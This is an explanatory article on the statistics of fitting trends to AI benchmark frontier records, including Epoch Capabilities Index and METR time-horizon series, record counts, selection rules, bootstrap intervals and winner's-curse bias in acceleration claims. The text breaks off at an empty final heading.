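# Fitting trends to AI benchmark records: small samples, error bars and claims of acceleration

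## What a frontier record is and what trend-fitting asks of it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run many AI models on the same benchmark and compare the scores. A model sets a record, or becomes a frontier point, when it scores strictly higher than every model released before it. A benchmark's records, ordered by release date, form its frontier series. Many numerical claims about the pace of AI progress come from fitting a line or curve to a frontier series. The slope is the speed of progress, and an upward bend in the trend is the evidence for acceleration.

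Fitting the trend takes only first-year statistics. The subject is hard because the series is short, usually ten or twenty points. Each point is an estimate with its own error, and it is in the series because that estimate was high.

### Two series long enough to fit

A single benchmark is rarely useful for long enough to establish a trend. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that further improvement no longer shows. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set in the style of an American high-school competition. By August 2025 GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder collection. A plot of GSM8K alone would show progress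 nearly stopping in 2023, while a plot of the competition problems alone would show no score above 10% until September 2024 and then 73% by December. Both shapes depend a good deal on how hard the problems in each test are.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

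expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the steepness with which scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of steepness with ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, and WeirdML, where α is 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The expected score for a model with a capability of 150 is 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

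The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If the same models do well on GSM8K and badly on FrontierMath, FrontierMath must be the harder test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now draws on 41. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, the method did not impose that trend.

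The units are arbitrary, though. Adding ten to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A slope in points per year therefore means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI points out, but the ratio of two slopes does not depend on the units. The index also reduces all of a model's abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short of them on GeoBench, which involves images.

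METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, chose human working time as its yardstick. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that ran from one second to 30 hours, and had each model attempt each task about eight times. They then fitted a separate curve to each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

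Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h, the model's time horizon, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The curve is the same S-shape that ECI uses, but difficulty is measured by human completion time instead of being estimated from the models' own scores. β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for 80% success as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

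The second stage fits a trend to the horizons. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, more than three thousand times as long. Kwa and colleagues took the logarithms of the horizons, which turns equal multiplications into equal steps, and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

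A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in two hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human completion times are also less certain for the longest tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced an enlarged set of tasks, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

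### Records, slopes and bends

The definition of a record sets no minimum margin. In the Epoch AI analysis of September 2026, GPT-5 scored 150.00. GPT-5 Pro set a new record two months later with 150.29. GPT-5.1 came a month after that and fell short with 149.63, although the difference between the last two scores is small compared with the error in either.

Take a straight line through the records, y = a + bt, with t the release date in years. The growth rate, or slope, is b. When y is the natural logarithm of a time horizon, b converts directly into a doubling time, the time in which the fitted horizon doubles:

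doubling time = ln 2 / b ≈ 0.693 / b

Ho and colleagues provide a case that crosses from one series to the other. On the raw scale of their paper, which differs from ECI points, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. From models that appear in both data sets they estimated that the log horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit. The slope of the log horizon is then 3.69 × 0.55 = 2.03 a year. The horizon grows by a factor of e^2.03, or 7.6, each year, and it doubles every 0.693 / 2.03 = 0.34 years, which is 4.1 months. (The main text of the paper gives about 5 months and a footnote gives 4. The footnote has the arithmetic right.)

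On this scale, acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. A constant doubling time doesn't count as acceleration, even though the horizon in hours climbs ever more steeply. Likewise, a straight line on ECI is steady progress by definition. Whether progress is accelerating therefore depends on the scale, and someone who cares about a quantity that is not linear in ECI points could see a different shape in the same records.

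Two departures from a straight-line trend matter here, curvature and breaks. Curvature is a gradual change in the growth rate. The simplest curved trend is y = a + bt + ct², where the growth rate at time t is b + 2ct, so a positive c means progress keeps speeding up. A break is a change at one date, τ. If the lines before and after the break meet at τ, the trend is y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ), and the growth rate is b before the break and b + d after it. A break can also include a jump in level, for example if a new kind of model starts out above the old line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

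Each extra feature adds a number to estimate from the same records. The straight line has two such numbers, the simple curve has three, and the joined break has four if its date is also unknown.

### How few points there are

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, its first analysis of acceleration, started with 149 models over four years. Keeping only the models that beat every earlier score left 17 points. The September 2026 analysis fitted one line to reasoning models and another to models without reasoning training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. METR's counts are of the same order of magnitude.

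| Analysis | Measure | Releases covered | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first acceleration analysis | ECI | December 2021 to December 2025 | 17 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026, reasoning models | ECI | September 2024 to June 2026 | 13 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026, non-reasoning models | ECI | March 2023 to February 2025 | 10 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1 | Time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | 17 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Time horizon | 2023 to 2025 | 11 |

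Five of the ten non-reasoning records were set after a reasoning model had scored higher. They are records only within their own class, so the 13 reasoning records and the 10 non-reasoning records do not form a single series of 23.

These series gain new points only when companies release better models, though better tests can make the existing points more precise. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 for Time Horizon 1.1, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The number of record-setting models also fell, from 17 to 11, because METR had re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available.

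The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The 13 reasoning records came at a similar pace, an average of 53 days apart. At that rate, an analyst would have to wait until about the spring of 2028 to have 26 of them.

### Standard errors, confidence intervals and the bootstrap

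Any estimate from limited data would change a little if someone collected the data again. The standard error is the typical size of that change. Because of this variation, Epoch AI runs most models many times on its own benchmarks. In one case, 16 runs of the same model gave an average score of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.03.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Going about two standard errors to either side of the estimate gives a rough 95% interval, in this case 0.49 to 0.61. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the whole exercise many times and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value.

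Slopes also have standard errors and intervals, which depend on both measurement error and scatter. Measurement error is the gap between a model's estimated score and the true score that unlimited testing would give. Scatter is the spread of true scores around the trend line. Running more tests reduces measurement error but not scatter.

The bootstrap is a way to get an interval without a formula. Suppose the series has ten records. A computer draws ten times from those ten, putting each one back after the draw, so some records turn up more than once and others are missing. It fits the line to this resampled series, saves the slope, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The range that holds the middle 90% of the slopes serves as a 90% interval. Each record is absent from about 35% of the resamples, so the bootstrap also gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on single models.

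What a bootstrap interval means depends on what is resampled. METR resamples task families, tasks and attempts, so its intervals describe what might happen with another set of tasks. Epoch AI's first acceleration analysis resampled the models instead.

### Speed, acceleration and cause

The easiest question to answer with a frontier series is how fast AI is progressing. This requires estimating one slope, and a dozen points that lie close to a straight line are enough to do that fairly well. Determining whether progress is speeding up requires comparing slopes, each estimated from fewer points, and the date of any change is usually unknown. According to the post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, when METR first raised the possibility of a faster trend from 2024, the evidence was six data points.

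It is even harder to tell why progress sped up, if it did, and more records of the same kind would help only a little. Epoch AI's April 2026 report notes that several changes arrived within the same few months: models began to produce reasoning text, companies used more computing power on each answer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) took a larger share of the work. A single frontier series can't separate the effects of changes that arrived together, though dates can provide evidence against a proposed cause. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and finds that several models without built-in reasoning were already on it. This suggests that reasoning models don't explain everything, though with so few points the starting date is itself uncertain.

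Forecasters care about acceleration because small differences in doubling time compound. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or six and a half doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run pace that Kwa and colleagues reported, it will reach a month in early 2029. If it doubles every four months, it will get there in mid-2027. Acceleration also matters for safety policy. Ho and colleagues wanted a way to detect sudden accelerations because AI systems that automate AI research might cause one. Many developers have also tied their precautions to measured capabilities, which works only if models don't improve too much between measurements. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI research at Anthropic had accelerated. According to a summary by Globaia, part of the evidence was a trend on Anthropic's own version of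 ECI.

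## Choosing which models count as the frontier

Records occur even when nothing is improving. Annual rainfall, for example, occasionally reaches a new maximum by chance. Probability theory gives the number of records to expect from chance alone, and that number is the baseline for any count of AI records.

### Records without progress

Suppose that n models are equally good, so that only luck separates their scores, and that no two scores are the same. Take the first k models in order of release. Each of them is as likely as any other to have the highest score of the k. The k-th model sets a record exactly when the highest score is its own, so its chance is 1/k. The first model is certain to set a record, the second has a chance of 1/2 and the tenth a chance of 1/10. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances:

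expected records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter, because the argument depends only on the order of the scores. The sum grows slowly, from 2.9 for ten models to 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand.

One model's success tells nothing about whether a later one will set a record, so the variances add up too. An event with probability p contributes p(1 − p), which gives:

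variance = (1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3 − 1/9) + … + (1/n − 1/n²)

For 200 models, the expected number of records is 5.9, with a standard deviation of 2.1. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978), Glick tested the theory on 65 years of Vancouver rainfall. He counted the record highs and record lows for each calendar month, reading each series forwards and backwards. The 48 counts averaged 4.77, against a theoretical 4.76. Sports results don't fit the theory, because athletes improve, and Glick notes that an unusually large number of records is a sign of a trend. A random series of 100 values has less than a 5% chance of containing ten or more records.

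### What steady progress does to the count

Now let the typical model improve by a fixed amount c from one release to the next. Older models fall so far behind that they stop being serious rivals, and a newcomer only has to beat the recent ones. The number of serious rivals levels off, and so does the chance of a record. Ballerini and Resnick proved this in 1985, with athletes in mind. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give an exact formula for the case where luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side. If b is the width of that curve,

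chance that the n-th model sets a record = (1 − e^(−c/b)) / (1 − e^(−nc/b))

As n grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the chance approaches 1 − e^(−c/b). If each release improves on the last by a tenth of the width, the tenth model has a 15% chance, and every model from about the fiftieth on has a chance between 9.5% and 9.6%. Without improvement, the fiftieth model would have a 2% chance.

So steady progress produces a steady stream of records. A stream that becomes faster may come from faster progress, but it may also come from more releases. Suppose that the typical model improves by v points a year and that companies release m models a year. Each release then improves on the last by v/m, and the number of records a year settles at

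m × (1 − e^(−v/(mb)))

Suppose v is five times b. Five releases a year then give 3.2 records a year, 20 give 4.4 and 60 give 4.8. Going from 5 to 60 releases raises the number of records by half, even though the pace of improvement stays the same. The ceiling is v/b, here five records a year, so extra releases matter less and less once there are many. If companies' models bunch more closely together, b shrinks and the ceiling rises, again with no change in v.

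A growing number of releases can keep producing records even if the models don't improve. Krug's *Records in a changing world* describes Yang's model of Olympic records, in which the number of competitors grows by a factor a between Games while their ability stays the same. The chance that a given Games produces a record settles at (a − 1)/a. Yang estimated a at about 1.08, which gives a 7% chance, far too low to explain how often athletes actually set records. But if the number of AI releases doubled every year, the same formula would give each year a 50% chance of a new record by luck alone.

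### Eighteen records from 206 models

Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists ECI scores for 230 models. Four small LLaMA models from Meta come before GPT-4, and 20 models come after Claude Fable 5 but do not beat its score. That leaves 206 models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, of which 18 set an overall record. If models were not improving and the scores came in random order, we would expect about 6 records, give or take 2, and fewer than one ordering in 50,000 would contain 18.

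Nobody needed statistics to learn that AI models have improved since March 2023. The yearly counts are more interesting.

| Period | Models | Records expected without improvement | Models that beat the standing record or came within 5 points of it | Actual records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from GPT-4 | 46 | 4.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 62 | 0.8 | 19 | 6 |
| 2025 | 60 | 0.4 | 26 | 7 |
| 2026, first half | 41 | 0.2 | 12 | 4 |

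Without improvement, the records would have stopped after the first year. They rose from one in 2023 to a rate of eight a year in early 2026, which looks like acceleration if one reads only the last column. Most of the rise happened between 2023 and 2024, because GPT-4 came out far ahead of everything else in the table and its record stood for 352 days. Many of the other 2023 models were small open ones with no chance of beating it, and only GPT-4's own June update came within five points.

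From 2024 on, several companies were releasing models close to the top. Six of the 19 contenders set records in 2024 (32%), 7 of 26 in 2025 (27%) and 4 of 12 in early 2026 (33%), so the number of records has roughly followed the number of contenders. This is only suggestive, because the five-point margin is arbitrary and the record-setters are among the contenders. Luck can also easily change a yearly count of six or seven by two, and the record counts for 2024 and early 2026 differ by no more than that.

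Companies also decide how many releases to divide their progress into. A developer that improves its score by six points can set one record with a single release or three records with releases two points apart, and the frontier ends up in the same place. The number of records is therefore poor evidence of acceleration, which has to be judged by how far the frontier moved in a given time.

### Strict records

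The usual rule is to count a model as part of the frontier only if it set a strict record, meaning it scored higher than every earlier model. This requires no judgement about which companies or products matter, and anyone can reproduce the selection from a table of dates and scores. It also shows how good the best available model was, which is what most people want to know.

The first model in any series is a record by default, so the starting point matters. A series that began with LLaMA-65B (109.7) would open with a jump of more than 16 points, because GPT-4 (126.2) came out 18 days later. Epoch AI starts with GPT-4 because it judges GPT-4 to be the first frontier model in the data.

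Analysts also need a rule for models released on the same day. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini together, and both beat every earlier model. Epoch AI kept only the better one, o1-mini. Counting every model that beat all models from earlier days would add five points to the series: o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Models can also tie for first place, at least in rounded scores. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on ECI. Under the strict rule, the later of the two is a record only if its unrounded score is higher. Scores also change. Claude Fable 5.1 was at 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and at 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October update. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index, as Barry (2026) explains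 in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A revision as large as Claude Fable 5.1's could erase a record with a margin as small as GPT-5 Pro's 0.29 points.

The strict rule has a deeper problem, which is that it selects scores for being high, and some of them are high by luck.

### Named flagship releases

An analyst can avoid much of that selection by choosing the models before looking at their scores. Epoch AI tried this in its April 2026 report, using only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which it called named releases, and leaving out minor variants. Disappointing flagship models stay in the series, which is appropriate if the aim is to track what the leading companies achieve with each generation.

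The drawback is that the data now depend partly on how companies name their products. Somebody has to decide what counts as a minor variant, and the decision can matter a lot. Five of the 18 ECI records belong to "Pro" versions of OpenAI models. Without them, 16 records remain, because the ordinary GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 replace their Pro versions, while o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro drop out with no replacement. Between 5 March and 9 June 2026, the frontier rose by 3.9 points with the Pro versions included (from GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5) and by 6.0 points without them (from GPT-5.4 to Claude Fable 5), which is about 50% faster.

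The rule also leaves out models from outside the three companies. This has made little difference so far, because no model from DeepSeek, xAI or Meta set an ECI record in this period, but the rule would exclude a new leader from any other company.

### The top few models at each date

Another option is to keep every model that ranked among the best k at its release. This gives more points, and a single lucky score has less influence. *Keeping scores* (Collins, Lengyel and Tollisen, 2006) shows that, without improvement, the i-th model enters the top k with probability k/i, once there are at least k models. With 206 models, about 23 would be expected to enter the top five, but in the ECI table 65 did.

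These extra points are real measurements of different models. But a top five always has five places, however weak the field is. PaLM 2-M qualified in May 2023 although it scored 18 points below GPT-4. A trend line through such points starts too low and is too steep, because it mixes the leaders' progress with the arrival of competitors. Counting only models within a fixed margin of the standing record, such as five points, avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the margin.

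Epoch AI has used a top-ten rule for training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. In its 2024 analysis, this rule gave compute growth of 5.3-fold a year for frontier models, and replacing ten with any number from 5 to 20 gave between 5.15 and 5.44. An older rule kept models whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of a two-year window, on a logarithmic scale, and it gave 3.7-fold growth on the same data. Using only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gave 10.9-fold growth, with a 90% interval from 4.0 to 62.6. The estimate in this analysis depended much more on the kind of rule than on the exact number of top models included.

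The word "frontier" can mislead here because Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines it by training compute, not test scores. Frontier models are those in the top ten by training compute at release, though an earlier version of the page used the top five. This definition can include models that score far below any record and leave out the ECI record holder if it was trained with relatively little compute.

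### Separate frontiers by class

If a new kind of model works differently from the old kind, a single line fitted to both may not describe either. This is the argument for fitting separate lines, as Epoch AI did for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year respectively.

To fit them, Epoch AI classed every model up to and including GPT-4.5, from February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Epoch AI says it did this for simplicity, and for most models it makes no difference. But this rule ends the non-reasoning series in February 2025, and developers kept releasing models that answer without a reasoning phase. Kimi K2, for example, came out in July 2025, four months before a separate version called Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, against 137.6 for GPT-4.5, which would have been a new non-reasoning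 record. Its score is also about three points above the extended non-reasoning line, so including it would make the slower trend somewhat faster.

Splitting the data also puts a break in the fitted trend before anyone has tested for one. Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so the split is justified only if they fit enough better.

### The daily maximum and daily interpolation

The other two versions of the data in Epoch AI's April report turn the records into a daily series. The daily maximum assigns each day the best score so far, so the series is flat between records and jumps at each new one. Daily interpolation draws a straight line between consecutive records and takes each day's value from that line.

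The daily maximum shows what the best available model could do on each date. Unlike the strict series, it weights each record by the number of days it stood. GPT-4 accounts for 352 of the 1,184 days from its release to that of Claude Fable 5, or 30% of the series, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's record of March 2025 accounts for only 16 days. In the strict series, each of these records is one of 18 points.

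Flat stretches also cause a problem when the pace of releases changes. Suppose developers' ability rises steadily by ten points a year. The best available model is on average five points behind that ability with one release a year, but only 0.4 points behind with one a month. Moving from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the daily maximum by more than four points relative to the underlying trend, which looks like a burst of progress. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for interpolating, since a straight line between records removes the lag.

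However, interpolation assigns scores that no available model had. On 30 October 2024, halfway between the releases of o1-mini and o1, the interpolated frontier is 139.7, while the best available model scored 136.6. The interpolated value also depends on o1, which was not released until December. This doesn't matter when describing the past, but an analyst testing forecasts has to redraw the line at each cut-off date using only models released by then. Otherwise, the next record leaks into the data used to predict it.

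### One series, six rules

A made-up series of six models shows the rules side by side.

| Model | Month | Score | Class | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | older | yes |
| B | 6 | 102 | older | no |
| C | 12 | 108 | newer | yes |
| D | 15 | 105 | older | yes |
| E | 18 | 109 | newer | no |
| F | 24 | 116 | newer | yes |

An ordinary least-squares line through the points that each rule selects gives these slopes:

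| Rule | Points | Slope, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict records | 5 (all but D) | 7.8 |
| Named flagships | 4 (A, C, D, F) | 7.5 |
| Top two at release | 6 | 7.5 |
| Daily maximum | 731 days | 6.2 |
| Daily interpolation | 731 days | 7.6 |
| Older class only | 3 (A, B, D) | 4.0 |
| Newer class only | 3 (C, E, F) | 8.0 |

Four of the single-line rules give slopes within 0.3 points a year of each other. The daily maximum is the exception because F's seven-point jump comes on the last day and affects only one of 731 rows. If the series continues for six more months without a new record, progress looks faster by this rule. The slope rises from 6.2 to 7.5 because F then accounts for half a year of rows. The slope through the strict records stays at 7.8.

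Splitting the same six models by class shows the pace doubling from 4 to 8 points a year. A single line through the strict records instead has a constant slope of 7.8 points a year and passes within two points of each record. With so few models, both descriptions are reasonable.

### Hundreds of rows, the same few models

The daily series contain no more information than the records they are built from. The 18 ECI records become 1,184 rows, which makes the data look much richer when plotted, but anyone could rebuild every row exactly from the original 18 dates and scores.

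In a series of daily maximums, the errors of neighbouring days are nearly identical. If GPT-4's score is two points too high, so are all 352 rows where it is the maximum. But the usual formula for the standard error of a slope assumes that each row has an independent error, so the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. Going from 18 rows to 1,184 makes it about eight times smaller. Hourly data would shrink it by another factor of five, even if nobody had tested another model.

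Epoch AI tested its ranking of the best-fitting curves by dropping part of the data and checking whether the ranking changed. For the series with one point per release, it dropped single models. For the daily series, it dropped continuous blocks of 10% of the data, because removing one day from a flat or straight stretch changes almost nothing. In a series of 1,184 days, such a block is about four months long and contains two records on average.

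Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data, even though the weights differ a good deal between them. The four results are only partly independent, because strict records, the daily maximum and daily interpolation all use the same list of models, and an error in one of those models' scores affects all three. Only the named releases add models that the strict rule excluded.

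## How picking the highest scores biases the growth rate

Suppose two models are equally capable, and unlimited testing would give each of them a score of 150. Real tests give one 151 and the other 149. The first model sets the record, the second drops out of the series, and the frontier appears to be at 151. If the errors had been reversed, the second model would have set the same record. Each model's score is right on average, but the higher of the two tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

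The overstatement grows with the number of models compared. If m models are equally capable and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the highest score is too high by e × s on average, where e is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Contenders (m) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected largest error (e) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

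Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on 14 public benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which two of 173 systems tied for first at 79.2%. They drew random sets of 268 tasks from the 500 and compared the winner's score on each set with its score on all 500. They then scaled down the average excess, because luck affects scores less on a larger set. They estimated that the top score was overstated by 0.9 percentage points.

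The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated effect of luck on the leaders' scores in early 2026. The comparison is a little rough because it applies that estimate to older records. Luck has a larger effect on benchmarks with fewer tasks. The leader's score was 3.9 points too high on a benchmark with 50 tasks and 0.1 points too high on one with 988. The effect shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

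### What luck adds to the slope

Overstated records bias the growth rate only if the overstatement changes over time. If every record is two points too high, the fitted line is also two points too high, but its slope is correct.

A growing field of contenders is one way for that to happen. The 90% intervals for record-setting models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table are 5.7 points wide on average. A 90% interval spans about 3.3 standard errors, so the measurement error is about 1.7 ECI points. Suppose the number of equally capable contenders rises from 5 to 20 over two years:

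overstatement at the start = 1.16 × 1.7 ≈ 2.0 points

overstatement at the end = 1.87 × 1.7 ≈ 3.2 points

added slope = (3.2 − 2.0) / 2 = 0.6 points a year

That is about 4% of the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models, and far too little to explain the gap between that rate and the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The real effect is probably smaller still, because the calculation assumes that the contenders are equal and their errors independent. When true ability varies, the winner is more often a model that deserved to win. If true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the luck in the winning score is

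e × s² / √(s² + τ²)

The added slope falls from 0.6 to 0.4 points a year when τ equals s, and to less than 0.3 when τ is twice s.

Errors shared by all the models don't affect which one scores highest. When Claude Fable 5 took the ECI lead, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September the scores were 162.5 and 161.7, so both had risen by more than a point while the gap between them had hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each model's interval describes its position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale, so some of the 1.7 points must be shared error.

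SWE-bench Verified shows roughly how much these two things matter. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in a leading group that the benchmark cannot reliably rank. If all 13 were equal and their errors independent, the top score would be 3.0 points too high on average. The estimate of 0.9 points is less than a third of that.

A fourfold increase in contenders is also a generous assumption. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of models that beat the standing ECI record or came within five points of it rose from 19 to 26. Even if all of them had been equally capable, this would have raised the overstatement by only 0.2 points. So 0.6 points a year is close to an upper bound on what a growing field can add to the estimated growth rate, as long as the measurement error stays about the same.

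### Flatter lines and false bends

The measurement error has shrunk over time. The intervals imply an error of about 2.2 points for the ECI records from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 1.3 points for the 2025 records. If five equally capable models competed for each record, the overstatement would fall from 2.6 points to 1.5. The fitted line would be too flat because the early records would be inflated more than the later ones.

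GPT-4's scores show how much an inflated start could matter. The March 2023 version scored 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and OpenAI's update three months later scored 121.9. The update may have been a worse model, or the March score may have been lucky. If the March version's true score was also 121.9 and nothing else changed, the slope of the non-reasoning series would be 8.3 points a year instead of 6.4, and the step up to 14 would be noticeably smaller.

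Poorly measured models also have a better chance of setting records, since a large error can raise a score a lot. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from December 2024, set a non-reasoning record by 0.9 points, but the interval around its score was 12.6 points wide. OpenAI's record-setting Pro models have wider intervals than the ordinary versions in all four pairs where Epoch AI gives both intervals.

The overstatement can make a straight trend look curved only if it changes at an uneven rate over time. The table below assumes that the true frontier rises at a constant rate and shows how much luck would add to the apparent growth in each of two years.

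| Contenders at start, after one year, after two | Measurement error at the same dates | Added in first year | Added in second year | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| 5, 10, 20 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 | +0.6 | +0.6 | too steep |
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | too flat |
| 5, 20, 20 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 | +1.2 | 0 | slowing down |
| 5, 5, 20 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 | 0 | +1.2 | speeding up |
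| 5, 5, 5 | 2.2, 1.3, 1.8 | −1.0 | +0.6 | speeding up |

If the number of competing models doubles steadily, the trend line gets steeper but stays almost straight. Growth falsely appears to accelerate only if the number of competitors jumps late in the period, or if the errors shrink and then grow again. The last row uses the errors of the actual ECI records, with 1.8 points for the 2026 records. These errors would make constant growth appear to speed up by about 1.6 points a year.

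This is again an upper bound, because models from 2023 and 2026 are far from GPT-5 on the scale, and models of the same period share much of the resulting uncertainty. But the pattern still points towards acceleration, so tests of ECI for curvature should allow for it.

### Selection before the data arrive

Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to Llama 4's release. A developer could test many variants, release the one with the highest score, and leave the other scores unpublished.

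How much picking the highest-scoring variant raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. In Arena's own simulation of identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That gain fades as users cast new votes.

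Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also separates real differences in quality between variants from luck in their scores; the original simulation mixed the two together. Finding the best variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark, so only the luck in the winning score is a bias.

Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise by publishing the better of two scores. Arena's stronger point is that the fresh votes steadily reduce the effect of luck in the original test.

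Most benchmarks have no such supply of new data. A developer who picks a variant for its score on a fixed set of tasks keeps the benefit of any luck in that score for as long as people use those tasks. Epoch AI leaves Arena-style ratings out of ECI but uses scores that developers report. It acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick these, and it tries to reduce the bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are flattering.

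The index may also take a maximum within each model. According to Aigazine, an update to ECI made it use each model's best result across all its settings, such as different reasoning modes. A model with six settings then has more chances of a lucky score than a model with one. If newer models have more settings, this would slightly increase the slope. Similarly, private testing biases the growth rate only if developers do more or less of it over time.

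METR warns that its time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5, which had scored higher on ECI than every model released before it. When a leading model is missing, a later, weaker model can set a record in METR's series, because it only has to beat the models that METR has measured.

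The post *How to game the METR plot* claims that METR only adds models it expects to advance the frontier. Skipping models that look weak would remove few records, but it would hide how many contenders there were and how often promising releases fell short. The post also counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range the frontier crossed in 2025, so a model that happened to solve one or two extra tasks could score a good deal higher.

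Sometimes nobody outside the company that built the strongest model can test it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the example of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release publicly. Claude Fable 5 was available, but on about 8% of the tasks in one independent index it passed the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The index counted those answers in Fable 5's score, which probably lowered it, so distortions at the end of a series don't always make progress look faster.

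### Ending on a record

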